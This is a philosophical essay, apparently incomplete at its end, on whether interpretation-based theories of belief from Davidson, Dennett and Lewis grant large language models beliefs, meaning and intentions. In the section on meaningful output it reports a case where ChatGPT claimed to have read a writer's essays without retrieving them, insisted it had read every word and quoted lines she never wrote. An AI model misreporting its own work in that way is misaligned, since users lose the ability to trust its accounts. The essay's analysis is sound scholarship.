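# Applying interpretation-based theories of belief to large language models

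## How interpretation is supposed to settle what someone believes

Interpretationism is the view in philosophy of mind that a system has given beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them is part of the best rational interpretation of its behaviour. The best-known versions come from two American philosophers, Donald Davidson (1917–2003) and Daniel Dennett (1942–2024). Davidson focused mainly on people and their speech, while Dennett also considered animals and machines. Both developed their positions decades before large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Philosophers now disagree about whether those positions imply that such programs have beliefs.

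Most of the controversy is about the words "if and only if". Nearly everyone accepts that we find out what other people believe by interpreting what they say and do. Interpretationists add that a belief exists if and only if the best interpretation includes it. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) give a version for attitudes in general (beliefs, desires, intentions and the like), on which a system has attitudes if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They point out that very simple creatures could pass this test, and that it doesn't mention consciousness or intelligence.

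In *Interpretivism* (his name for the same family of views), the philosopher Alex Byrne imagines an Ideal Interpreter, a human being without faults of attention or reasoning. On this view, someone believes that snow is white if and only if the interpreter, given suitable information, would ascribe that belief to him. She must not already know his beliefs, or the claim becomes trivial. Byrne rejects the view but finds it stated plainly in Davidson, who says that what a fully informed interpreter could know about a speaker's meanings and beliefs "is all there is to learn".

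An interpretationist assigns a person a whole set of beliefs and desires at once and asks whether the set makes sense of everything the person does. This can sound like behaviourism, but behaviourism holds that believing it is raining just is being disposed to do certain things, such as taking an umbrella. Someone who believes it is raining but enjoys getting wet will leave the umbrella at home, so no single belief has its own fixed set of behaviour. Byrne distinguishes the two theories by whether they need an interpreter. If believing that snow is white were the same thing as being disposed to produce the words "snow is white", we could drop the interpreter without losing anything. Interpretationism needs her because her own sense of what is reasonable decides which attributions are best.

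The interpreter can also consider facts about what is inside a person. Suppose a person turns out to be a hollow shell that someone steers from Mars. If that discovery would make us stop attributing beliefs to him, Byrne says, we can simply let the interpreter know about it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable as having certain beliefs is enough for having them, from supplemented interpretationism, which also requires some further background condition. The choice matters for machines because a supplement could exclude language models however well they talk. *AI Wellbeing* nonetheless concludes that, on every viable version, language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act, have beliefs and desires.

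The main rival to interpretationism is representationalism, which holds that a belief is an inner state with the right causal role. Perception and inference produce it, and it combines with desires to produce action. A representationalist can therefore imagine a perfectly interpretable creature that has no beliefs because no inner state plays that role, or a belief that no interpreter would ever detect. Applying this view to language models means looking inside the network. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes the usual procedure, which is to list the typical functions of belief, desire and intention, find an inner state that fits exactly one of these descriptions, and classify it accordingly. The paper argues that this procedure also needs behavioural evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein look for both inner representations and dispositions to act, and they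 do not regard the data as decisive.

*Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire* examines the philosopher Robert Williams's account, which combines the two approaches. He holds that a creature must be in an inner state that plays the belief role to have a belief, as representationalists require, but that what the belief is about depends on which interpretation makes the creature most rational. Some interpretationists therefore need evidence about a model's internal states to establish that it has beliefs, so such evidence doesn't automatically count against interpretationism.

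### Radical interpretation

Davidson's method starts from a thought experiment he adapted from his mentor, W. V. Quine. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a first guess. Davidson's version, radical interpretation, is more demanding because the interpreter has to work out the speaker's meanings, beliefs and desires with no prior knowledge of any of them. To work out the meanings, she builds a theory that gives the condition under which each of the speaker's sentences is true.

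The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes an interpreter who knows no German and meets a German speaker. She can tell that he holds a sentence true, meaning that he asserts it or assents to it, before she knows what it means. She can also see what is happening around him. Over time, she notices that he holds "Es regnet" true when and only when it is raining nearby.

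That pattern does not yet tell her what the words mean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* quotes Davidson's description of holding a sentence true as a "vector of two forces", the meaning of the words and the beliefs of the speaker. If she knew that "Es regnet" means that it is raining, she could work out his belief, and if she knew that he believed it was raining, she could make a good guess at the meaning. But she knows neither, and has to work out both from the same observation.

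Davidson breaks the circle with the principle of charity, which combines two assumptions. The first, coherence, is that the speaker's beliefs largely fit together and that he reasons logically. This lets the interpreter find structure in his speech before she can translate any of it. For example, if he holds a compound sentence true only when he also holds both its parts true, the word joining them probably means "and". The second, correspondence, is that he is largely right about his surroundings, so he believes roughly what she would believe in his place. If rain is falling on them both, she takes him to believe that it is raining. She can then hypothesize that his sentence "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining.

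She then tests the hypothesis on other occasions and in other sentences, because testing one sentence at a time would never be enough. A theory could say that "Der Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green, and that claim would be true, since snow is white and grass is green. She can find the mistake because speakers also point at snow and say "Das ist Schnee", and a theory that linked "Schnee" to grass would get that sentence wrong. So she ultimately has to test her theory of the whole language against the evidence.

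Interpreters need charity to make sense of a speaker, not as a kindness. Davidson holds that a creature whose noises showed no consistency at all would not be a confused thinker, because there would be nothing to interpret. The principle still allows for error, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading it as an order to maximise agreement. The interpreter should attribute a false belief to a speaker whenever the speaker's history and situation make the mistake easier to understand than its absence.

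Davidson gives an example of this in his 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. Ketches and yawls are both sailing boats with a smaller second mast towards the stern, and they differ in where that mast stands. A ketch sails by and your friend admires the "handsome yawl". He may have misjudged the position of the mast, in which case he means what you mean by "yawl" and has a false belief about the boat. Or he may see the mast perfectly well and use "yawl" for boats that you call ketches, in which case he has made no mistake about the boat. Davidson thought the second reading more plausible if your friend's eyesight is good and nothing blocks his view. More evidence would help, such as what he calls the next boat or where he puts the mast if you ask him to draw the boat. If you change the meaning you assign to his word, you also have to change the belief you attribute to him,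 and vice versa.

Sometimes several incompatible attributions of belief, desire and meaning fit all the evidence equally well, and no further evidence settles the matter. This is called indeterminacy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Davidson's case of a woman who calls emeralds "blue". You can take her to mean green and be right about emeralds, or to mean blue and be wrong. Davidson held that either interpretation is acceptable if you use it consistently. He also allowed that "Rome" might refer to an area a hundred miles south of Rome, so long as "is a city in Italy" applied to areas a hundred miles south of Italian cities. Every sentence would then keep its truth value.

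Quine concluded that there is no fact about what anyone means. Davidson compared the rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures. In his view, the structure that all the good interpretations share is what is real. The comparison fits the Rome example better than the emerald example, because changing scales never makes a correct reading incorrect, whereas what the woman said is true on one interpretation and false on the other.

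A harder objection concerns how much the interpreter has to know. Byrne imagines someone on a walk who sees a motionless rabbit, thinks "a rabbit", gives no sign of it and soon forgets. He certainly believed for a moment that there was a rabbit ahead, but an interpreter who watched his every movement would miss it. To catch the belief, she would have to know what he would have done in other circumstances, for instance that he would have mentioned the rabbit to a hunter if he had met one on the path. No anthropologist or ordinary observer has a body of such knowledge. Byrne regards this as fatal to Davidson's and Dennett's versions of interpretationism. Even if it isn't, it gives interpretationists a reason to include what a creature would do in the behaviour that needs explaining, which moves them away from the model of a linguist who records what she observes.

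### Dennett's stances and Lewis's Karl

Dennett approached the subject through prediction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three predictive strategies, which he called stances. From the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from its material make-up and the laws of nature, as with a pot on a burner. From the design stance, we predict what it will do from what it was built or trained to do. We can predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs it ought to have given its situation and which desires it ought to have given its needs, then predict that it will do whatever is sensible given those beliefs and desires.

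Dennett's standard example was a computer that plays chess. Tracing its circuits to predict the next move is hopeless in practice, and knowing its general design hardly helps. Its opponent does much better by assuming that it wants to win and sees the threat to its queen. Dennett is an interpretationist because he also held that to be a believer is to be a system whose behaviour is "reliably predictable via the intentional strategy". To have a particular belief, on his view, is for that belief to be part of the most predictive interpretation of the system. He accepted that two interpretations might predict equally well, and that no deeper fact would then decide between them.

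According to *AI Wellbeing*, Dennett held that attributing beliefs to a system must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. This was his reply to the objection that interpretation-based theories would count far too many things as having beliefs. Saying that a thermometer believes the room is warm, for example, explains nothing more about it than those other approaches do.

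David Lewis, another American philosopher, published his version in 1974 under Davidson's title, *Radical Interpretation*. Lewis starts with all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including his movements, what acts on his senses and how he responds. He asks which beliefs, desires and meanings these facts fix, not how anyone might find out. In a line that Byrne quotes, the question is "how do the facts determine these facts?" Byrne does not count Lewis as an interpretationist, because the interpreter in this version is only a figure of speech. But Lewis still holds that principles of good interpretation fix the attitudes, which brings him close to Davidson and Dennett.

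The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six of these principles:

- Charity: Karl believes and desires what he ought to, allowing for his circumstances and his evidence.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: he is willing to assert only what he takes to be very probably true.
- Generativity: the meanings of his sentences follow in a simple and uniform way from a finite set of rules.
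- Manifestation: his attitudes normally show in his dispositions to behave, and particularly in his speech.
- Triangle: what he means and believes comes out the same whichever language the interpreter uses to report it.

The order in which Lewis applies his principles matters as much as the principles themselves. He first applies charity and rationalization to Karl's conduct as a whole to work out his beliefs and desires. He then uses truthfulness to connect these with Karl's sentences. If Karl says only what he thinks is true, and we already know what he thinks, we can work out what his words mean. Lewis complained that Davidson relied too heavily on language and neglected the mental side. Lewis was also more optimistic than Davidson about indeterminacy. If two interpretations gave Karl radically different beliefs and both met every principle perfectly, Lewis would have concluded that the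 list was missing a principle.

Davidson, Lewis and Dennett disagree about how much language matters. For Davidson, an interpreter has to work out what someone means and what they believe together, from the same evidence, and he later argued that only speakers have beliefs. Lewis treats speech as one part of a person's conduct, and nothing in his first step requires Karl to talk. Dennett counts a chess computer as a candidate for having beliefs even though it does not speak. But Byrne notices a gap in Dennett's account, because it relies on our everyday skill at reading people, which does not extend to strangers whose language we cannot understand. A language model's conduct, unlike a person's, is nearly all text. This gives Davidson's interpreter plenty to start with but leaves much less for Lewis's first step, which draws on everything Karl does.

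### What an interpreter has to go on

The three accounts use several kinds of evidence. One is the sentences that the speaker will assert or assent to. Another is the circumstances that cause those utterances, since the interpreter could learn nothing from "Es regnet" if she could not also see the rain. A third is the subject's choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from Davidson in which someone adds sage to a stew. We explain this by supposing that he wants the stew to taste better and believes that sage will improve it. The same act would fit a cook who wanted to ruin dinner and believed that sage was disgusting, so a choice, like an utterance, is the joint product of two unknowns. Davidson later used decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice, to separate them. Byrne's rabbit example suggests a fourth kind of evidence, which is what the subject would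 have said and done if things had gone differently.

### How a language model is made and run

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe its basic task as estimating the probability of each possible next token given the tokens before it:

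P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" a high probability. In pretraining, developers run the network over text and computer code, often trillions of words. Whenever it assigns too little probability to the token that came next, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In posttraining, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of prompts with good replies, and then on people's rankings of competing replies, to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Many developers now also reward the model for solving problems whose answers a program can check.

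These facts belong to the design stance and do not by themselves rule out the intentional stance. Pretraining shaped the model by rewarding it for predicting tokens, but that goal does not fully describe what the trained model can do. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference from this training goal to the claim that the model only predicts tokens. They are equally wary of taking good performance at face value, since a model can succeed on a test by exploiting superficial patterns and then fail when someone rewords the question.

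The model's weights normally stay fixed while someone uses it. The text it can draw on must fit into its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once, which is hundreds of thousands or more in leading models. The window holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. It doesn't include anything from earlier conversations unless a program adds it. An instance is a model together with the text of one conversation or task, and a popular model runs in many instances at the same time.

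The model's output at each step is a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs it turns the scores into probabilities, usually by the rule

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

and then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is sampling. The number T, the temperature, controls how much chance enters: close to zero the software almost always takes the top-scoring token, and higher values give unlikely tokens more of an opening. One question put twice to the same model can therefore get two different answers, and an interpreter has to decide whether to treat the difference as a change of mind, as noise, or as a sign that there was no settled opinion to begin with. She also gains something that nobody has with a human speaker. She can restore the conversation to any earlier point, ask a different question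 there, and see what the model would have said, as often as she likes. Byrne's walker gets only one walk.

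## Whether fluent output makes a model a speaker with beliefs

Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) that only a creature with language can have beliefs. He had animals in mind, and the argument counts against their having beliefs. Language models produce more language than any person could, but whether the argument favours them depends on how each step of it works and on whether a model's output is speech.

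### Davidson's argument that belief needs speech

Donald Davidson's "Rational Animals" discusses an example from Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and runs up a nearby maple, but the dog misses this and barks up the oak. Malcolm thought we would naturally say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. Davidson asks what belief we are attributing to the dog. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? A person who didn't know the trees' ages could believe the first without believing the second, but the dog would bark up the same tree in either case.

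A belief is fine-grained if it is about something under one description and not another. Someone can believe that Cicero was bald without believing that Tully was, because he doesn't know that they are the same man. Davidson's first premise is that behaviour without speech cannot decide between such descriptions. Critics reply that it can decide between some of them. If a dog believes that a cat went up an oak, a few experiments would rule out that it thinks of the oak as "the oldest tree in sight", because nothing a dog does depends on the ages of trees. The dog's own way of thinking of the oak may match no English phrase, but that doesn't show that it has no belief. We could also say only that the dog believes, of that tree, that the cat went up it. Davidson replied that the dog must still pick out the tree somehow, so some description would have to fit the way it does so, even if we needn't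 supply one.

Davidson's second premise is that having one belief requires having many related ones. To believe that the cat went up an oak, a creature needs some idea of what a tree is, which might include believing that trees grow, need water and can burn. He did not think there was a fixed list, but if a creature had none of these beliefs, we would have no reason to say that its belief was about a tree. An obvious objection is that a dog's set of beliefs need not resemble ours. It might know trees only as tall, solid things that cats escape up, and that might be enough for a cruder belief about the oak.

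These two premises suggest how much behaviour an interpreter must observe before she can attribute even one belief. Davidson rested his main argument on a third and a fourth. The third is that a believer must have the concept of belief. His example is the surprise of emptying your pocket and not finding the coin you thought was there. Davidson says that to be surprised you must notice that your belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. So a believer has to understand that she can be wrong.

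The premise that having beliefs requires a concept of false belief is probably the hardest to accept. Three-year-olds can tell you where their toys are. Yet in an experiment Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, children of that age generally could not predict that a boy would look for his chocolate where he had left it if his mother had moved it while he was away. If such young children have no concept of false belief, Davidson's premise implies that they have no beliefs about their toys either. It also seems that a creature could be startled when its expectation fails without having any thoughts about the expectation.

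The fourth premise is that a creature gets the concept of error only by interpreting speech. An interpreter continually has to decide whether a speaker is mistaken or means something unexpected, as with the friend who called a ketch a yawl. This gives her a use for the distinction between what someone believes and what is true. Davidson admitted that he had shown at most that communication is enough to acquire this distinction, and he did not know how to prove that it is necessary.

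Even if all four premises are true, they show only that belief requires speech, not that speech is enough for belief. A parrot can learn to say "good morning" without believing anything about the morning, and Davidson requires a believer to understand other speakers as well as make sounds. So a model's fluency cannot establish that it has beliefs, though it might mean that Davidson's reason for denying beliefs to the dog doesn't apply to the model.

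### What a model can show that the dog cannot

In a hypothetical conversation, a user tells a model that Eve Marsh, the village baker, won Sunday's road race, and that somebody who signs letters "the Heron" has been writing to the local paper to complain about the race. When the user asks whether Eve Marsh won, the model replies that she did. When the user asks whether the Heron won, the model replies that it doesn't know who the Heron is, but that the winner seems unlikely to complain. The user then reveals that Eve Marsh is the Heron. The model replies that the Heron did win, that its guess was wrong, and that the baker has been complaining about a race she won.

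Current chatbots could easily produce this invented exchange. If we take the replies at face value, the model at first believed that Eve Marsh had won without believing that the Heron had, although they are the same woman. Davidson thought barking could never express this kind of distinction. The replies also bear on his other premises, since the model connects winning with having no reason to complain and describes its earlier guess as a mistake.

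Treating two names differently is weak evidence of belief by itself. A program that searches documents for a string of letters will return different results for "Eve Marsh" and "the Heron", and we don't need to attribute beliefs to it to explain this. The model provides better evidence after the user reveals that Eve Marsh is the Heron, when it applies what it had said about each name to the other and withdraws what no longer fits. An interpreter can also go back to the point before the revelation and ask other questions, such as whether the Heron can bake.

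Lederman and Mahowald give an example that bears on Davidson's second premise. If you tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask what else is true of Lu, it might reply that Lu is human, does research, teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. You could explain these answers in terms of the training data and the weights, but in practice you could not use that explanation to predict them. It is much easier to suppose that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history and has some general beliefs about such people.

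All this assumes that the replies are sentences that mean what they appear to mean. If they are only marks that happen to look like English, the model has not distinguished Eve Marsh from the Heron, and it is in the same position as the dog.

### Whether the meaning comes from people

One view is that a language model's replies are meaningful but people supplied all the meaning. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues call language models a "cultural technology", like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald develop a version of this view called bibliotechnism, which holds that models are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

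Something without a mind can produce meaningful words by copying them. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", her word refers to the poet. The same word in a later printing also refers to him, because a chain of copying leads back to what she wrote. A copy would refer to him even if the page had blown into a faulty photocopier and been copied by accident. Lederman and Mahowald call the biographer's meaning basic and the copy's meaning derivative. They reserve basic meaning for agents, so a bibliotechnist has to say that a model's words have only derivative meaning. This is difficult to explain when a model writes a sentence that nobody has written before, because there is no original sentence for it to copy.

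To solve this problem, Lederman and Mahowald start with much simpler programs. One picks single words at random from a collection of texts. Each word still refers, because the program copied it from somewhere. But if the program printed "Shakespeare was born in 1564", that would be an accident, as if the wind had blown sand into the shape of a sentence, and they judge that the sentence as a whole would mean nothing. Another program replaces the name in a sentence that a person wrote, and might produce "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody has ever written it, but they judge that it is meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

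A language model does something more complicated. Preserving grammar would not be enough to give its output meaning, since a grammatical sentence can still be nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model preserves intelligibility. They count a string of words as intelligible if someone could understand it in line with the conventions of the language. Models trained on intelligible text nearly always produce intelligible text, while models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. New sentences can therefore get both the meanings of their words and their coherence from human writing.

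This gives bibliotechnists a reasonable account of the village conversation. The replies would mean what they seem to mean, but the model would have no beliefs about the race. So meaningful output does not by itself show that the model is a speaker.

### Names that nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald then describe a harder case for bibliotechnism. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them, and give facts about them so that the user could guess who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But presumably nobody in the training data had called him Marion Starlight, so the model had no earlier use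 to copy.

They also describe a task in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts, and then discusses the picture using those names. Here, even the things the names refer to are new.

There is little experimental evidence for this. GPT-4's reply is a single example, and in an earlier version of the paper Lederman and Mahowald say they are assuming models can complete both tasks in order to see what would follow. That assumption looks safe enough, given how well models now handle drawings and code. It is harder to say what success would show.

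On a standard theory that goes back to the philosopher Saul Kripke, a person introduces a name by intending to use it for a particular individual. If the model intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, we can explain the new name as we would explain one that a person introduced. If the model had no intentions, we have to find the relevant intention in someone else, change the theory, or deny that the name refers to anyone.

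Lederman and Mahowald consider several people who might supply the intention:

- The people who gave feedback during posttraining might supply it. But Lederman and Mahowald expect that base models, which have had no such feedback, could coin names well enough for their output to be just as meaningful.
- The user might intend the name to refer to whoever fits the description. But a machine could send the same prompt by chance, and they think the name would still refer to Robespierre.
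- The reader might supply the meaning. They consider this the most promising option and discuss a version on which output means whatever would give its interpreter the most knowledge. Their counterexample is a frog that has evolved to make a noise like "rain" only on nights before it rains. You could use the frog to forecast the weather, but it wouldn't be speaking English.
- The model's creators might have had a general intention that covered new names. A thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, and its display still refers to that temperature because of what its makers intended.

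Their objection to the last suggestion is that two teams might build the same model for different purposes, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's output meant anything. But they also hold that "Shakespeare was born in 1564" means something when an admirer writes it in the sand and nothing when the wind makes identical marks. If origin can make that difference for marks in the sand, a bibliotechnist could accept that it makes a difference for models too.

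### Meaning without a speaker

Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, argues that the designers do supply the meaning. His thermostat has no intentions, but the temperature it displays is true when it works as its makers intended. He also imagines sharing an email account with his son, who has the same first name. When the bank's software sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to only one of them, though nobody at the bank was thinking of either. The general intentions of the bank's programmers and staff are enough to determine which one. In the same way, he says, ChatGPT's designers meant it to answer questions with true sentences, and they succeeded.

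Wheeler thinks the model's origin matters as well as its design. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating an exact double of him, and claimed that the double's words would mean nothing. Wheeler says the same about an accidental double of ChatGPT that nobody had trained on human writing. But he rejects the philosopher Steffen Koch's suggestion that models pick up names from texts the way people pick them up from each other. In his view, training uses the texts only as data about sequences of words, much as you might count how often "and" appears in philosophy books. He supports this with ChatGPT's description of its workings, which is weak evidence because the model could produce such a description without any access to how it works.

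If Wheeler is right, a model can produce true sentences and be no more of a believer than a thermostat. Davidson made a similar point in "Rational Animals" about a heat-seeking missile. He thought someone who knew nothing about missiles would be mistaken to say that it wanted to destroy the aeroplane it was following, because the missile moves as it does because of what its designers wanted and believed.

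The comparison with a missile has limits, though. The aims of the missile's designers explain fairly well why it turns when the aeroplane turns. The aims of ChatGPT's designers explain why it tries to be helpful, but they explain very little about why it would decline to say whether the Heron won and then change its answer. To explain that, we need to mention what the user had told it. Davidson also thought the missile lacked the potential for the rich behaviour that a thinking creature must have, and a language model's behaviour is much richer than a missile's.

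Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that a model's output can have its ordinary meaning even if the model has no intentions. They base their account on social conventions and mechanical processing, which they say people's use of language also depends on. If Anthropic's chatbot Claude produces "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence is true. Stone and Stojnić deliberately set aside whether Claude means by it that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

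Stone and Stojnić's main example is a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She wanted ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It said it would judge the essays by reading them, then called the first one "stunning" without having retrieved it. Later it insisted that it had read every word, and it quoted lines that she had not written. They point out that we can accuse the chatbot of inventing quotations only if its sentences mean something, because otherwise it would not have made any false claims.

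### The argument that the output is meaningless

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that the sentences language models produce don't mean anything. They claim that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has the right kind of intentions, and that language models lack such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first claim with the example of a woman called Sita, who sees something stuck in a window and thinks it is a bat, the animal. "A bat is stuck in the window," she says. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally assume she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said was false. If so, "bat" meant the animal because she intended it to, even though all her listeners reasonably understood it differently.

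They apply the same reasoning to words that are not ambiguous in this way. Any sequence of sounds could belong to countless possible languages, and even real varieties of English differ. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in Britain and about footwear in Canada. A speaker therefore needs an intention that connects her words with one set of conventions. The intention need not be conscious. On their account, Sita has a separate concept for each meaning of "bat", and her intention consists in one of those concepts explaining what she says.

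Stone and Stojnić reject the requirement, and slips of the tongue seem to support them. If a passenger says "turn left" when she has "right" in mind, her words still mean that the driver should turn left. But Davidson is closer to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because he held that what someone's words mean depends on how she intends her listener to understand them. An interpretationist who follows him can't simply adopt Stone and Stojnić's solution and needs to show that the model has intentions.

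Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that fluent output doesn't make a model a speaker with beliefs. The tokens that a model works on need not correspond to meaningful units. For example, the token for "bat" is the same whether the text is about animals or cricket. Similar networks can process images or proteins, and one can't tell from the numbers alone that they represent language. Training rewards the model for predicting tokens, so if it has any intentions, they are to predict tokens. And because sampling involves chance, the model can give incompatible answers to the same question, whereas a person might phrase an answer in different ways that all express the same belief. These reasons are separate from the better-known worry that text alone gives a system no contact with the things words refer to, which Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated with an octopus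 that eavesdrops on people's messages.

These reasons vary in strength. The one about "bat" applies only to the first stage of processing. The network starts with the same vector, or list of numbers, for "bat" each time, but its later layers change that vector to reflect the surrounding text. After a passage about caves, the vector will differ from the one produced after a passage about cricket. The model can therefore register the difference, though this doesn't prove that it has two concepts. The comparison with proteins shows that this kind of network need not deal with language, but it doesn't settle what a particular network has learned from English. Inconsistent answers are a more serious problem, because an interpreter also relies on consistency.

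Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why a language model's output seems meaningful and why people learn from it. They compare the output to a trail in the sand that an ant has accidentally made in the shape of an English sentence. We can read the trail by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, and they call what we find by doing so "ersatz meaning". If you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it produces a sentence containing the word "bat", you take the word to refer to the animal because that makes the sentence relevant and informative. On their view, there is no fact about which sense of "bat" the chatbot meant.

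They accept that a photocopy of a book has derived meaning, but deny that a model's output does. To argue for this, they imagine a community whose language has the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If the statistical patterns in that community's texts were the same as in English, a model trained on them could end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on English. They conclude that the model must be sensitive to those patterns and not to intelligibility.

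This does not quite refute Lederman and Mahowald. They define intelligibility in terms of strings that someone could understand, and the strings in the imagined texts are the same as English ones, so changing what they mean doesn't make them unintelligible. A bibliotechnist can also say that a real model's words mean what English words mean because it learned them from English speakers. The example does show that you could not determine from the weights alone which of the two languages the output belonged to.

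### Starting from answers and suggestions

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start with ordinary observations of what ChatGPT does and leave theories of meaning until later. They observe that it answers questions and makes suggestions when asked for advice, and they combine these observations with general principles about how mental capacities are connected. According to these principles, a system that answers a question has understood it and knows something about the subject, and knowing something involves believing it. Making a suggestion is an action, and actions involve intentions. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

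The argument depends almost entirely on its first step, the observation that ChatGPT answers questions. A departure board answers the question of when the next train leaves, and we don't conclude that it knows or believes anything. If "answers" has only this weak sense, the observation is obviously true, but the rest of the argument does not follow. If answering a question requires knowledge, the rest may follow, but sceptics will dispute the observation.

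Cappelen and Dever reply that people who say that ChatGPT understood a question mean it literally and aren't pretending. This contradicts Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of how we read a model's output. But people can mean something literally and be wrong. Lederman and Mahowald mention ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Someone who talked to it for an hour might sincerely think that it had beliefs, but you can predict its replies, including its failures, much better if you know that it matches patterns in what the user types.

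Cappelen and Dever are more persuasive when they criticise common arguments against models having minds. One is that because models predict text, they only predict text. Millière and Buckner also reject this inference, which Cappelen and Dever compare to concluding that Michael Jordan is just a basketball player because he is a basketball player. Another is the assumption that mistakes or strange behaviour show that a system has no mind. Children make things up, give irrelevant answers and refuse to defend what they say, but nobody doubts that they have thoughts.

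That is a good reply to anyone who thinks Guinzburg's conversation proves that ChatGPT had no beliefs. But an interpreter still has to make sense of what ChatGPT said about reading Guinzburg's essays. The interpreter could suppose that it was lying, that it was mistaken about what it had done, or that those sentences didn't express any belief. To decide, the interpreter would need to find out whether ChatGPT's claims about what it had read ever depended on whether it had retrieved the text. If they didn't, there would be little reason to treat them as expressions of belief, even if its answers about Spain and France formed a coherent pattern.

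### Whether the reasoning goes in a circle

The case for counting models as speakers may now look circular. If output is speech only when there are intentions behind it, we have to show that the model has intentions, but the main evidence for them is that it seems to speak.

Sceptics can also face the charge of begging the question. Cappelen and Dever consider a sceptic who claims that text prediction completely explains what a model can do. If what the model can do includes understanding questions, the sceptic has conceded that it understands them. If the sceptic excludes understanding from what the model can do, he has assumed what he was supposed to prove.

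Interpretationists have a more helpful answer, because they already face the same problem with people. Davidson's interpreter had to work out what "Es regnet" meant and what the German speaker believed at the same time, without knowing either first. This is a bit like solving two equations with two unknowns. The equation x + y = 10 does not determine either number on its own, but together with x − y = 4 it gives x = 7 and y = 3.

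An interpreter of a model can start with the hypothesis that the model's words have their English meanings, that it believes certain things about Eve Marsh, and that it intends to tell the user what it believes. She then tests the hypothesis by asking more questions. Lederman and Mahowald say that a good explanation of this kind makes accurate predictions, applies in many different circumstances, and is easy to use. A false statement does not have to count against the explanation. If the model wrongly says that Lu teaches at Harvard, an interpreter who attributes that belief to it can predict that it will also place Lu's office in Cambridge.

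The hypothesis could also fail. If the model contradicted itself whenever it was asked a follow-up question, on any topic, Lederman and Mahowald's interpretationist would conclude that it had no beliefs. The ant cannot answer a question about the sentence it accidentally wrote, and the frog can make only one noise. Because evidence can count against the hypothesis, the interpretationist is not just assuming that the model speaks and then using that assumption to prove that it has intentions.

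Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept all of this and still say that the model has no intentions. They think of an intention as a connection between inner concepts and what someone says, so good predictions would not be enough if those concepts were missing. Williams's version of interpretationism, which also requires an inner state that plays the belief role, would leave a similar question open, though a version concerned only with behaviour would not. So the disagreement is largely about what an intention is, and more conversations with the model are unlikely to resolve it.

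For the same reason, the example of Marion Starlight will be more convincing to people who already find interpretationism plausible. Everyone else must still either explain how a new name can refer to Robespierre without an intention or deny that it does. Even if we attribute an intention, it may be unclear whose it is, since a model can produce the words of many different characters.

The interpretationist's answer also depends on having enough evidence to determine both what the model's words mean and what it believes. Davidson's interpreter worked out what "Es regnet" means by watching the weather. Someone who reads a chatbot's reply about rain usually skips this step. She knows English and knows that the model learned from English text, so she assumes that "rain" means rain. If she had only the text and did not know the language, she could find out which sentences the model treated as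 consistent and which it inferred from others, but she could not compare them with the weather.

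## Whether a model shares a world with its interpreter

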